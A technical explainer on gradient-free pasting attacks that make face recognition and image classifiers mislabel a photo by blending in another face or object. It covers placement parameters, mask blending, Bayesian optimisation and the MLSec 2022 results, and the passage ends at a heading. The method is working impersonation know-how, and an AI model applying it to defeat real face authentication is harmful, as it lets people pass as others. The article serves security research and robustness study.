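# Pasting attacks on image classifiers: changing a model's answer by inserting an object or a face, without gradients

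## What is a pasting attack, and what does the attacker need to know?

A pasting attack changes the answer of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, by inserting a picture of an object or a face into the image. The attacker adjusts only the inserted picture's position, size, rotation and transparency until the answer changes. For example, the attacker might paste person B's face near the edge of a photograph of person A, perhaps so far out that the border cuts off half of B's face. A face recognition system may then identify the person as B, even though A's face is still fully visible in the middle.

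Bunzel and Graner described the method in *Face Pasting Attack* (2022), after it won them third place in a competition on fooling a face recognition model. Their workshop paper, *A Concise Analysis of Pasting Attacks and their Impact on Image Classification* (2023), extended it from faces to objects in general.

The source image is the photograph that the attacker alters, and the target class is the label or identity that the attacker wants. In the example, the source image is the picture of A and the target class is the identity B.

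### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A classification network takes in all of these numbers and computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These values are all positive and add up to 1. The value $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$, and the class with the highest confidence becomes the label. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test classifiers, and the usual networks for it have 1,000 classes.

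Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a classifier cannot give a confidence near 1 to both the dog and the car in the same photo. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, suspect that training makes this problem worse, because an image may contain several items but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to detect the most salient item. If they are right, then to change the model's answer, an inserted object only needs to be more salient than what was already in the picture.

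Face recognition can work in the same way, with one class for each known person. That is awkward when new people keep arriving. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, point out that earlier systems trained such a classification layer and then took the numbers from a layer further back to represent strangers, in the hope that these would generalise. FaceNet, which they built at Google, maps each face directly to an embedding, a list of 128 numbers scaled so that the vector has length 1. The training examples come in threes: two pictures of one person, $a$ and $b$, and a picture $n$ of somebody else. Training pushes the network $f$ towards

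$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2 + 0.2 < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

so that faces of the same person end up close together and other faces lie further off by a margin. The squared distance between two embeddings runs from 0, for identical vectors, to 4, for opposite ones. In the paper's opening illustration, with pairs of faces under varying pose and light, a threshold of 1.1 sorts every pair correctly into "same" and "different".

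*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that a system can do with embeddings. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, while identification compares one image with many and returns a name. FaceNet uses the distance threshold for verification and finds the nearest stored embeddings for identification.

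The embedding network usually receives only part of the photograph. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A separate detector first finds the face. The system then crops and aligns it, resizes it to the network's input size, computes the embedding and compares that with a gallery of known faces. When the picture contains two faces, the answer can depend on which of them ends up in the crop. That may be why a face at the edge of the frame can decide the result, but this is a guess, because the competition's organisers told contestants nothing about how their model worked internally.

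### What the attacker can observe

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the training data. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's output changes as each number in the image changes, so it is a very good guide to which pixels to alter and in which direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this information and can only send images and read the model's answers. Each image sent and answer read is one query. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

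Knowing only part of a system can help an attacker less than expected. Croft and colleagues ran attacks using the gradients of the embedding network they were targeting, but the system cropped faces with a different detector from the one the attack assumed. In the worst pairing of detectors, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22%.

"Black box" also covers situations that are quite unlike one another, because the answers can be more or less detailed. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, distinguish three levels:

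- The model returns its confidence in every class.
- The model returns the confidences of the top few classes only, which the survey considers the most likely case for commercial services.
- The model returns a bare label, such as "match" or "no match".

An older experiment shows how much this matters. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made small pixel changes to ImageNet photographs until a classifier gave a label chosen in advance. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the confidences available, 49,624 with only the top label and its confidence, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Methods have improved a great deal since, and NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000 queries, but an attacker who sees scores still has more information than one who sees only labels.

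The 2022 competition does not fit neatly into any of these levels. For each image, its interface returned the confidence in the target class and a stealthiness score between 0 and 1 for how similar the altered image was to the source image. Contestants could not see the confidence in the other classes, but they could always see the target's, even when it was far from being the top class. A service that lists only its top five classes shows an attacker no score for the target until the target enters the list.

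An earlier experiment suggests that at least the first step of a pasting attack is easy when the attacker sees only labels, a case Bunzel and Graner left to future work. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) cut the regions most indicative of the target class out of photographs of that class, scaled and shifted them at random, and blended them into the image under attack. They prepared 50 such candidates per image and tried them in order, starting with the least altered and using only the label the model returned. At least one candidate worked for each of the 1,000 test images, typically among the first ten tried. They used a second network of their own to find the regions, but expected any other method of cutting out an object to work too. They then used the pasted image as the starting point for a search that shrank the change until a person could hardly see it.

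So the attacker doesn't need the weights, the gradients, the architecture or the training data, but does need some answer from the model to react to and a usable picture of the target. In the competition, the organisers supplied photographs of all ten people whom the model could name. Against another system, the attacker would first have to find a picture of B.

### Goals and routes

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) writes these conditions as $f(x^*) \neq y$ and $f(x^*) = t$, where $f$ is the classifier, $x^*$ the altered image, $y$ the true label and $t$ the target. The targeted condition is much harder to meet by accident. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack could succeed just by changing the answer from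 one dog breed to another, as Diehl and colleagues remark.

For faces, a targeted attack is called impersonation, where the attacker tries to be identified as a chosen other person. In dodging, the untargeted attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, being identified as anyone else is enough. Pasting suits impersonation because the attacker chooses the target by choosing which picture to paste.

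There are also two ways to attack a black-box model. In a query attack, the attacker sends an image, reads the answer, adjusts the image and tries again. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns and can take gradients from, and then uses it on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake. Bunzel and Graner use pasting as a gradient-free query attack, which searches by comparing the outputs of the images already tried. Other query attacks, including the one by Ilyas and colleagues, use queries to estimate the gradient that the attacker cannot compute.

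### What the attacker is free to change

A perturbation attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual limit is $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, which means that no number in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. The simplest method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is to compute the gradient of the model's error and move every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice.

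With an optimised patch, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small region of the image. Brown and colleagues computed a patch for the class "toaster", printed it and laid it on a table next to a banana. The network had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the patch in view it labelled it "toaster" with 99%. They used gradients to optimise the patch over many images, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles so that one printed sticker would work in many scenes.

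A pasted picture also covers a limited area, but here the attacker takes its content from an existing photograph and does not redesign it. Only the placement and the blending are open. The notation of Brown and colleagues makes the relation to patches exact. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image that results from putting patch $p$ on image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, and let $\hat{y}$ be the target class. Their patch is

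$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

A pasting attack uses the same operation but searches over the other variables. The attacker holds $p$ and $x$ fixed and looks for the $l$ and $t$ that make $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))$ large, within any limit on how much the image may change.

### The size of the search

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and a perturbation attack may adjust all of them. Gradients make this manageable. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient by nudging each number up and down in turn, but that takes two queries per number, or 301,056 queries for one complete estimate.

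Early researchers looked for ways to search over fewer numbers. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) searched for a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, and enlarged it to fit a photograph of 299 by 299, which has 268,203. *AutoZOOM* (2018) applied the same idea with learned compression and cut the number of queries on ImageNet by at least 95%. Without the compression, that attack had no success within 200,000 queries.

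The pasted face of 2022 had five settings for its placement: horizontal position, vertical position, width, height and angle. Transparency added one or two more. Bunzel and Graner controlled it with an alpha mask, a map that gives each pixel of the pasted picture a value from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully opaque), so that the hair and background around the face could disappear. If $m$ is the mask, $q$ the pasted picture after scaling and rotation, and $x$ the source image, each pixel of the result is

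$$x^* = m\,q + (1-m)\,x$$

Hand-drawn masks had two tuned settings, which shifted and sharpened the boundary between clear and opaque. Masks cut out by a face-segmentation program had one, the width of a blur. The total is therefore seven settings for hand-drawn masks and six for segmented ones, though treating size or transparency differently would change the count by one or two.

With so few settings, even crude methods may be feasible. Five values for each of seven settings give 78,125 combinations, which is too many to try one by one against most systems but few enough for a sensible search to cover with a modest sample. If the attacker instead changed every number in a 224 by 224 image, and could only move each one up or down by a fixed step, the count of possible images would have more than 45,000 digits.

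The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of pasting, because the photograph of B supplies thousands of pixel values that the model already associates with B before the search begins, while a perturbation attack has to find its own. But the pasting attacker has very little freedom, since they can only produce the photograph of A with some amount of one particular picture of B on top. If none of those images changes the model's answer, the attacker has to find another picture.

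## How does the attack choose where and how to paste?

A pasting attack is a loop of trials in which a search procedure uses the scores so far to pick the next placement. Bunzel and Graner ran this loop 200 times for each pair of source image and target.

### Placing the picture

Let $T$ be the operation that resizes the target picture $q$, rotates it and moves it to its place on a canvas the size of the source image $x$. The mask $m$ has to go through the same operation, because otherwise it would no longer line up with the face. The full version of the blending formula is therefore

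$$x^* = T(m)\odot T(q) + (1-T(m))\odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the pasted picture the transformed mask is 0, so the source image stays as it was.

*BB-Patch* (2024), a paper on black-box patch attacks, gives almost the same formula for putting a patch on an image, but it transforms the inverted mask, $1-m$, while the formula above transforms $m$ first and then subtracts the result from 1. The two can give different results at the borders. For example, if a program shifts the inverted mask to the right and fills the gap on the left with zeros, that strip of the source image turns black.

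Scaling, rotation and translation (moving the picture without turning it) combine into a single affine map, a map that keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If $(u, v)$ is a point of the target picture, measured from its centre, its position in the source image is

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s_x & 0 \\ 0 & s_y \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} c_x \\ c_y \end{pmatrix}$$

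Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the horizontal and vertical scales, $\theta$ is the angle, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the final position of the face's centre. A point that starts 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves out to 120 pixels under a horizontal scale of 120%. A rotation of 30° then puts it 104 pixels to the right of the centre and 60 pixels below it, since vertical image coordinates usually increase downwards. If the centre is at (300, 200) in the source image, the point lands at (404, 260).

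A general affine map of the plane has six free parameters. This one has five because it leaves out slanting, which would turn an upright rectangle into a leaning parallelogram. The formula scales before it rotates, but Bunzel and Graner do not specify whether their attack does the same. The order matters only when the two scales differ, in which case rotating first would slant the face a little.

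They set the range of each setting to what they considered reasonable:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Centre of the face, horizontal and vertical | Positions in the source image, with about half of the face allowed to fall outside the border |
| Width and height, set separately | 60% to 180% |
| Rotation | −40° to 40° |
| Bias $b$, for hand-drawn masks | 0 to 1 |
| Slope $w$, for hand-drawn masks | 5 to 40 |
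| Blur $\sigma$, for automatic masks | 0 to 20 |

The scales allow large changes in a face's size and shape. The largest pasted face has nine times the area of the smallest, and a face at 60% width and 180% height has three times the original's ratio of height to width.

### Drawing the mask

Cutting away the background of the target's photograph also keeps the stealthiness score up, because a whole rectangle would hide more of the source image than necessary. The competition had only ten target faces, so Bunzel and Graner could paint a mask for each one in a simple graphics editor. They highlighted the parts of the face that they thought a recognition system would find relevant, using a continuous range of values between 0 and 1. The search then reshaped the painted mask $M$ with two settings:

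$$M^* = \text{sigmoid}\big((M-b)\cdot w\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at $t = 0$. The bias $b$ therefore determines which painted value becomes half opaque, and the slope $w$ determines how abruptly the mask goes from clear to opaque around that value.

For example, suppose a pixel has the painted value $M = 0.6$, with bias $b = 0.5$ and $w = 20$. The sigmoid's input is $(0.6 - 0.5) \times 20 = 2$, which gives an opacity of 0.88. If the pixel's value is 100 in the source image and 200 in the target picture, the result is $0.88 \times 200 + 0.12 \times 100$, or about 188, so the pixel comes mostly from the target. Raising the bias to 0.7 changes the sigmoid's input to −2 and lowers the opacity to 0.12. The result is then about 112, and the pixel comes mostly from the source image.

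At the ends of their ranges, these settings change the opacity of the face and its background as well as the face's outline. With $b = 1$, even a pixel with the highest painted value is only half opaque, so the whole face is translucent over the source image. With $b = 0$, a pixel that the attacker left blank is still half opaque, so the background that the mask was supposed to remove is visible. With $b = 0.5$ and the lowest slope, 5, opacity runs only from 0.08 to 0.92, while a slope of 40 gives an almost clean cut-out.

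The automatic masks come from a version of BiSeNet made for faces. BiSeNet is a neural network that divides a picture into regions. Its output is binary, so each pixel either belongs to the face or doesn't. A Gaussian blur then softens the mask by replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it, and the setting $\sigma$ controls how far the averaging reaches. On a long straight edge, an ordinary Gaussian blur gives an opacity of 0.5 at the edge and 0.84 at a distance $\sigma$ inside it. A pixel 20 pixels inside the face is therefore still slightly transparent with $\sigma = 20$, but practically opaque with $\sigma = 5$.

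The blur mainly changes the rim, so it can't fade the middle of a large face as a high bias can. But it requires no painting, which matters with more than a handful of targets.

### Turning two scores into one

Most search methods need a single number to rank the images, so the attacker has to combine confidence and stealthiness. An attack counted as successful if the target had the highest confidence of all the classes and the stealthiness was at least 0.5. Beyond that, the contestants competed on confidence alone. Bunzel and Graner chose to maximise

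$$\text{confidence} + \min(0.5,\ \text{stealthiness})$$

Above 0.5, more stealthiness adds nothing to this sum. Below 0.5, losing 0.1 of stealthiness costs exactly as much as losing 0.1 of confidence.

The score is flawed because it lets higher confidence make up for missing the stealthiness threshold, which the competition did not allow. An image with a confidence of 0.99 and a stealthiness of 0.45 fails, yet it scores 0.99 + 0.45 = 1.44. An image with 0.90 and 0.70 passes but scores only 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40. A failing image outranks a passing one whenever its lead in confidence is larger than the amount by which it misses the threshold.

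The flaw probably did little harm in the competition. Confidence can't exceed 1, so once the search has a passing image with confidence $c$, a failing image can outrank it only by missing the threshold by less than $1 - c$. At $c = 0.90$, failing images with a stealthiness between 0.40 and 0.50 can do so. The final images had an average confidence above 0.9999, and at that level the margin is less than 0.0001. The attacker also knows the confidence and stealthiness of every image and can discard the failing ones at the end. On a harder model, where no passing image reaches a confidence near 1, the same objective could keep directing queries towards images that fail the threshold.

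The cap at 0.5 also meant that the objective did not reward further gains in stealthiness, even when they would barely have reduced confidence. Bunzel and Graner found that they could raise the stealthiness of their hand-masked images by about 20 points summed over all 90 attacks, or roughly 0.22 per image, while losing only about 0.03 in summed confidence. The objective made sense for a contest ranked by confidence, but an attacker who cared about how the image looks would want a different one.

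The objective couldn't include the condition that the target must have the highest confidence, because the interface never returned the confidences of the other nine classes. If the ten confidences add up to 1, this hardly matters, because any target above 0.5 must rank first.

One fix is to rank every failing image below every passing one, for instance by scoring passing images by their confidence and failing images by stealthiness − 0.5, which is negative. This gives the right order, but the score jumps at the threshold, and a search method designed for smooth changes will handle the jump badly. Another option is to model confidence and stealthiness separately and favour placements that are likely to pass. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) treats constraints that themselves take a lot of time or resources to check as an extension of the basic method.

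Choosing weights is a common difficulty when people add up competing goals. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) warns chemists that it is hard to choose weights for a sum of, for example, a catalyst's activity, stability and cost. The usual alternative is to look for the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an attack's effectiveness and stealth as such a pair of goals, and describes searches that keep a population of compromises. Applied to pasting, such a search would return a range of images, from the most effective at fooling the model to the least altered, and the attacker would then choose among them.

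### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

To maximise their objective, Bunzel and Graner used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest value of a function when each evaluation is expensive. In this case each evaluation costs one query. For one source image and one target, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Try 50 initial placements and record their scores. Such initial points are often random, Frazier notes, or spread out to cover the space.
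2. Fit a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the scores. For any untried placement, it gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Use an acquisition rule, a formula that turns prediction and uncertainty into a single value, to find the most promising untried placement.
4. Build that image, send it to the classifier and add its score to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all 200 queries are gone, then keep the best image.

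Searching for the best placement in step 3 uses no queries because it runs entirely on the attacker's computer. The attacker can evaluate the acquisition rule thousands of times before sending one image.

The Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar placements get similar scores. It treats the unknown scores as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which two scores are more strongly correlated the closer their settings are. A common choice for the covariance of two placements $a$ and $a'$ is

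$$k(a, a') = \alpha_0 \exp\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_i (a_i - a_i')^2\Big)$$

with a separate factor $\alpha_i$ for each setting. A large factor means that the score changes quickly with that setting. In many implementations the software fits these factors to the data, so it can find out during the search that, for example, position matters more than size.

After $n$ trials with scores $y$, the prediction for a new placement $a$ is again a normal distribution, with

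$$\mu_n(a) = \mu_0 + k_a^\top K^{-1}(y - \mu_0), \qquad \sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_a^\top K^{-1} k_a$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the score expected before any trial, $K$ holds the covariances among the placements already tried, and $k_a$ holds the covariances between each of them and the new one. After a single trial with score $y$, if the new placement has correlation $\rho$ with the tried one, its predicted score is $\mu_0 + \rho(y - \mu_0)$, and the uncertainty shrinks from its starting value $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

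Bunzel and Graner do not name their acquisition rule. The most common one, according to Frazier, is expected improvement, which serves here as an illustration. If $f^*$ is the best score so far and $f(a)$ the unknown score of placement $a$, the rule picks the placement with the largest value of

$$\text{EI}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(a) - f^*,\ 0)\big]$$

A placement that turns out worse than the current best costs nothing in this formula, while one that turns out better counts by the size of the gain. Suppose that the expected score was 0.7 at the start, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and that the only trial so far scored 1.3. Four untried placements then compare like this:

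| Correlation with the tried placement | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (almost the same placement) | 1.29 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 (close by) | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 (further off) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 (far away) | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.004 |

The best placement to try next is the one close by, because an almost identical one would score about the same again and a distant one would be very unlikely to beat 1.3. As the search tries more nearby placements, the uncertainty about their scores falls and the search shifts towards regions it has not visited. This is the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

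The rule that Bayesian optimisation uses for choosing what to try next may not matter much. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020) compared expected improvement with three other rules in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, which made small pixel changes, worked equally well with all four.

Pasting is close to an ideal case for Bayesian optimization. According to Frazier, the method is usually applied to a continuous function with at most about 20 settings, each with a simple range, and a budget of a few hundred evaluations. The pasted face has six or seven settings, and the attack had a budget of 200 evaluations. Six or seven is also within the 5 to 15 design variables that Yu and colleagues give as typical of the materials research they want to speed up. Attacks on individual pixels suit the method only if they search over far fewer numbers than the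 image contains, as ZOO did. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) did this too, with budgets of 100 to 200 queries, and Shukla and colleagues searched over at most 972 numbers.

Continuity is the condition most likely to fail. Moving a face by one pixel hardly changes the image, but if a face detector runs before the recognition network, that shift may determine which of the two faces the detector passes on. The confidence would then jump from near 0 to near 1. A Gaussian process smooths over this jump and predicts intermediate scores on both sides of it, which wastes some queries but doesn't stop the search.

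### Why random placement can be enough

A much simpler attacker could skip the Gaussian process and try random placements. Let $p$ be the share of all allowed placements that succeed. The chance that at least one of $n$ random trials succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one placement in ten works, 22 random trials have a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, and 50 trials have a more than 99% chance. If one in a thousand works, 200 trials have an 18% chance.

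The number of settings affects this formula only through $p$, which can be large for pasting because every candidate already contains a real photograph of the target.

Diehl and colleagues placed their cut-outs at random and typically needed no more than ten tries. In the competition, Bunzel and Graner's attacks first succeeded after fewer than ten queries on average, so the typical attack succeeded during the 50 initial trials, before the Gaussian process started.

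Searching without gradients also works for a related attack, which rotates or shifts the whole photograph a little. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), a few random tries were usually enough to find a harmful rotation or shift, while methods that follow the gradient were ineffective. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a plain grid search finds the most harmful transformations. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than the coarser grid did.

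These experiments moved the whole image instead of pasting something into it, and they counted any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen identity. But they suggest that a pasting attacker loses little by having no gradients. Even with full access to the model, following the gradient of the placement settings may be a poor way to search, because the search can easily get stuck at a placement that is better only than its immediate neighbours.

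Random search is weaker at finding the very best placement. If a top score requires each of seven settings to fall within the right fifth of its range, a random placement has a one in 78,125 chance of success, and 200 tries will almost certainly miss. If only the two position coordinates have to be right, the chance is one in 25, and 50 random tries have an 87% chance of at least one hit. Bunzel and Graner found that position mattered far more than the other settings, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. A guided search should still help raise an already high confidence, for example from 0.95 to 0.9999, and this improves a ranking based on summed confidence. Their competition paper reports no run of 200 purely random placements, so it is hard to tell how much of the final confidence came from the Gaussian process.

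### When the model returns only a label

When the model returns confidence scores, the attack can learn even from a trial that fails. If one placement gives the target a confidence of 0.02 and another gives 0.20, the second is the better place to continue, even if neither changes the answer. If the model returns only labels, the attack can't tell which of these two failed placements is better. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) describes the use of scores as following the changing confidence scores towards a good region.

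For Bayesian optimisation, Shukla and colleagues gave every failed image a score of −1 and every successful one a score of 0. Until the first success, all the scores are equal, so a Gaussian process with a prior mean of −1 predicts −1 everywhere. Expected improvement is then about 0.4 times the predicted standard deviation, so the search always picks the placement least like those already tried and spreads its trials evenly over the space. This is somewhat better than random sampling, which can try nearly the same placement twice, but the search has no information about which direction is better.

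Spreading trials out can work well when successes are common. Shukla and colleagues tested an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range and make up to 1,000 queries per photograph. Any wrong label counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 67% of the photographs given to ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, and the successful attacks took 46 queries on average. The best earlier label-only method in their comparison succeeded on 10%. When the attack had to produce a particular label, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and with a 10% limit on pixel changes, it succeeded 49% of the time.

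Duwe and colleagues ran into the same problem with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds the next generation from the best of them. Their fitness measure adds a large penalty to every image that fails to change the label. If every image in a generation fails, the penalty is the same for all of them and can't guide the search. They therefore widened the search in every generation until one image succeeded, and only then started refining it.

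A pasting attack should lose little by searching without guidance before its first success, as long as a good share of placements work. If one placement in ten works, the attacker can do without guidance. If only one in a thousand works, guidance might reduce the search from several thousand queries to a few hundred, although even confidence scores help little if they stay at zero for nearly every placement.

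Even after the first success, an attacker who sees only the label can't tell how confident the model is. In a ten-class system, a target can come first with a confidence barely above 0.1, and the label is the same as it would be at 0.9999. The attacker therefore can't maximise confidence, or tell a safe placement from one that a little image compression would undo. They can still make the change less visible. If they can measure the similarity of the original and altered images on their own computer, they can shrink or fade the pasted face step by step, checking each time that the label still holds. This tends to produce images that only just fool the model, whereas Bunzel and Graner used the competition's confidence score to find images that the model assigned to the target class with near certainty.

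## How many queries did the attack need?

In the 2022 competition, the pasting attack needed about eight queries on average before the model first returned the target. Bunzel and Graner used the rest of their 200 queries per image pair to push the confidence closer to 1. Eight queries is very few for a black-box attack, but the number depends heavily on what the competition counted as success.

### The competition

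The contest was the face recognition track of MLSec 2022, the fourth Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which ran from 12 August to 23 September 2022. Adversa AI, an AI security company, prepared one photograph of each of ten celebrities. Contestants had to alter each photograph in nine ways, so that the model would identify the person as each of the other nine celebrities. That makes 90 pairs of source image and target.

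Adversa AI's announcement, *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition*, presented the task as a story about an internet company that wants its customers to log in with their faces. In the story, the company's security team had hardened the model after trying attacks on it, but Adversa AI did not specify how. The announcement did say that the system finds a face in the photo, crops it and then uses the crop for recognition, so contestants knew slightly more than Bunzel and Graner suggest when they call the system a complete black box. The cropping step also makes it more plausible that a pasted face works by ending up in the crop, though nobody has published a test of this on the competition's model.

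Contestants had to get the target ranked first with a stealthiness of at least 0.5. They were scored on their total confidence over all 90 images, so the maximum score was 90.

The organisers' accounts differ on how much stealthiness counted. In June 2022, Adversa AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022) promised points only if the altered face "looks identical to the original face". The August announcement set a stealthiness threshold of 0.5 for success and used stealthiness to break ties. After the contest, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), a report by one of the co-organisers, described the stealthiness score as purely informational and said that the scoreboard used only confidence. The results page, Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), said that the judging used both confidence and stealthiness.

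Confidence alone appears to have decided the ranking. Adversa AI gives totals for the entries in places one to four and six, and these five rank in order of confidence. Zhe Zhao's team came second with the lowest stealthiness of the five, while Jérôme Rony came fourth with the highest. No two of the five tied on confidence, so a tie-breaker would not have applied among them.

CUJO AI set no rate limit and did not count queries in the final results. The face recognition track received 891,640 queries in six weeks, and the winner, Alexander Meinke, used more than any other contestant.

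Outside a competition, an attacker has more reason to limit queries. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* that attackers usually pay for each query and that some defences look for long series of similar images. An attack that finishes within ten queries costs almost nothing and gives such a defence little to detect.

### What the 90 attacks achieved

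Bunzel and Graner ran their attack on all 90 pairs twice, once with the masks they had painted by hand and once with the automatic ones. They also merged the two runs by taking the better result for each pair:

| Run | Average queries to first success | Total confidence (of 90) | Total stealthiness (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn masks | 7.689 | 89.9953 | 58.23 |
| Automatic masks | 9.467 | 89.9921 | 54.83 |
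| Best of both, according to the paper | – | 89.9963 | 61.19 |
| Best of both, according to the organisers | – | 89.9983 | 57.69 |

A successful attack took about 7.7 queries on average. For each pair, Bunzel and Graner counted the queries used up to the first success, then averaged the counts over all pairs. They call this figure a "minimum" in the paper's abstract, and Adversa AI repeated the phrase, but some attacks must have succeeded with fewer queries.

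The totals show that the attack succeeded on all 90 pairs. With hand-drawn masks, the confidences add up to 0.0047 less than the maximum of 90, so every one was above 0.995. The query averages are also consistent with counting all 90 pairs, since 692 queries divided by 90 is 7.689 and 852 divided by 90 is 9.467.

It is less certain that every final image passed the stealthiness threshold. The total of 58.23 averages 0.65 per image, which is well above the threshold, but individual images could have scored below it.

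Attacks with hand-drawn masks needed on average 1.8 fewer queries per pair than attacks with automatic ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If the number of queries varies from pair to pair about as much as it would in random trials, each average is uncertain by almost one query in either direction. Bunzel and Graner give no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether drawing the masks by hand was worth the effort.

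The hand-masked run used 18,000 queries (200 for each of 90 pairs), but only 692 of them, about 4%, were needed to get one successful image for every pair. The rest were used to raise the confidence, which mattered for the ranking but might not matter to an attacker. The merged submission drew on both runs, so it used 400 queries per pair, or 36,000 in total. Adversa AI's summary gives approximately 200 queries per attack for the final score, which omits this doubling.

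These totals also exclude the queries used to develop the attack. Bunzel and Graner tried several search settings, including different numbers of total and initial queries, before settling on 200 total and 50 initial. The contest allowed unlimited queries, so they had no reason to count the development queries.

The last two rows of the table should be identical, but the organisers list slightly higher confidence than the paper does, and a stealthiness of 57.69 instead of 61.19. Perhaps Bunzel and Graner submitted a different selection of images from the one they described, but neither account explains the difference. Adversa AI calls Rony's stealthiness of 61.05 the highest of all competitors, which is true only if the organisers' figure for Bunzel and Graner is right. Bunzel and Graner place third either way, because both of their confidence scores fall between the second-placed entry's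 89.9995 and the fourth-placed entry's 89.9845.

### Which settings mattered

Bunzel and Graner also tested how each setting of the paste affected the confidence and the stealthiness. They call this an ablation study, which means removing or varying one part of a method at a time to find out what it contributes.

Position affected both scores far more than any other setting. Putting the target's face on top of the source face raised the confidence sharply, because it hid most of what identified the original person. It also lowered the stealthiness, in some cases so much that the attack failed. Even with the source face covered, a confidence of exactly 1.0 was hard to reach for some pairs.

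Placing the pasted face near the edge of the source face or of the image avoided the problem. With up to half of the pasted face outside the frame, the stealthiness score could come close to 1.0 while the confidence remained high. A human viewer would easily notice a second face in the corner of an image, and Bunzel and Graner suspected that the organisers had calibrated the score badly.

The size of the pasted face did not correlate with confidence, though larger faces made the attack less stealthy. The cropping step may explain the lack of correlation. If the system resizes every crop to the same dimensions before recognition, a small pasted face gives the network much the same input as a large one. But size could still matter, because the correlation could also be close to zero if medium-sized faces worked best and both extremes worked badly.

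Rotation had a small effect. Queries with almost no rotation had an average confidence of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for angles near ±40°. The target would still rank first at 0.88, so tilting the face usually didn't make the attack fail.

The two averages probably reflect good placements more than typical ones, because the search favours places that have already scored well. The comparison between the angles may also be slightly unfair, because Bayesian optimisation tends to explore the ends of each range, where it has the least information. The queries near ±40° may therefore include more poor positions. A cleaner test would vary the angle with position and size fixed. Bunzel and Graner don't describe such a test, and they leave a more complete evaluation of the settings to future work.

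### Two more models

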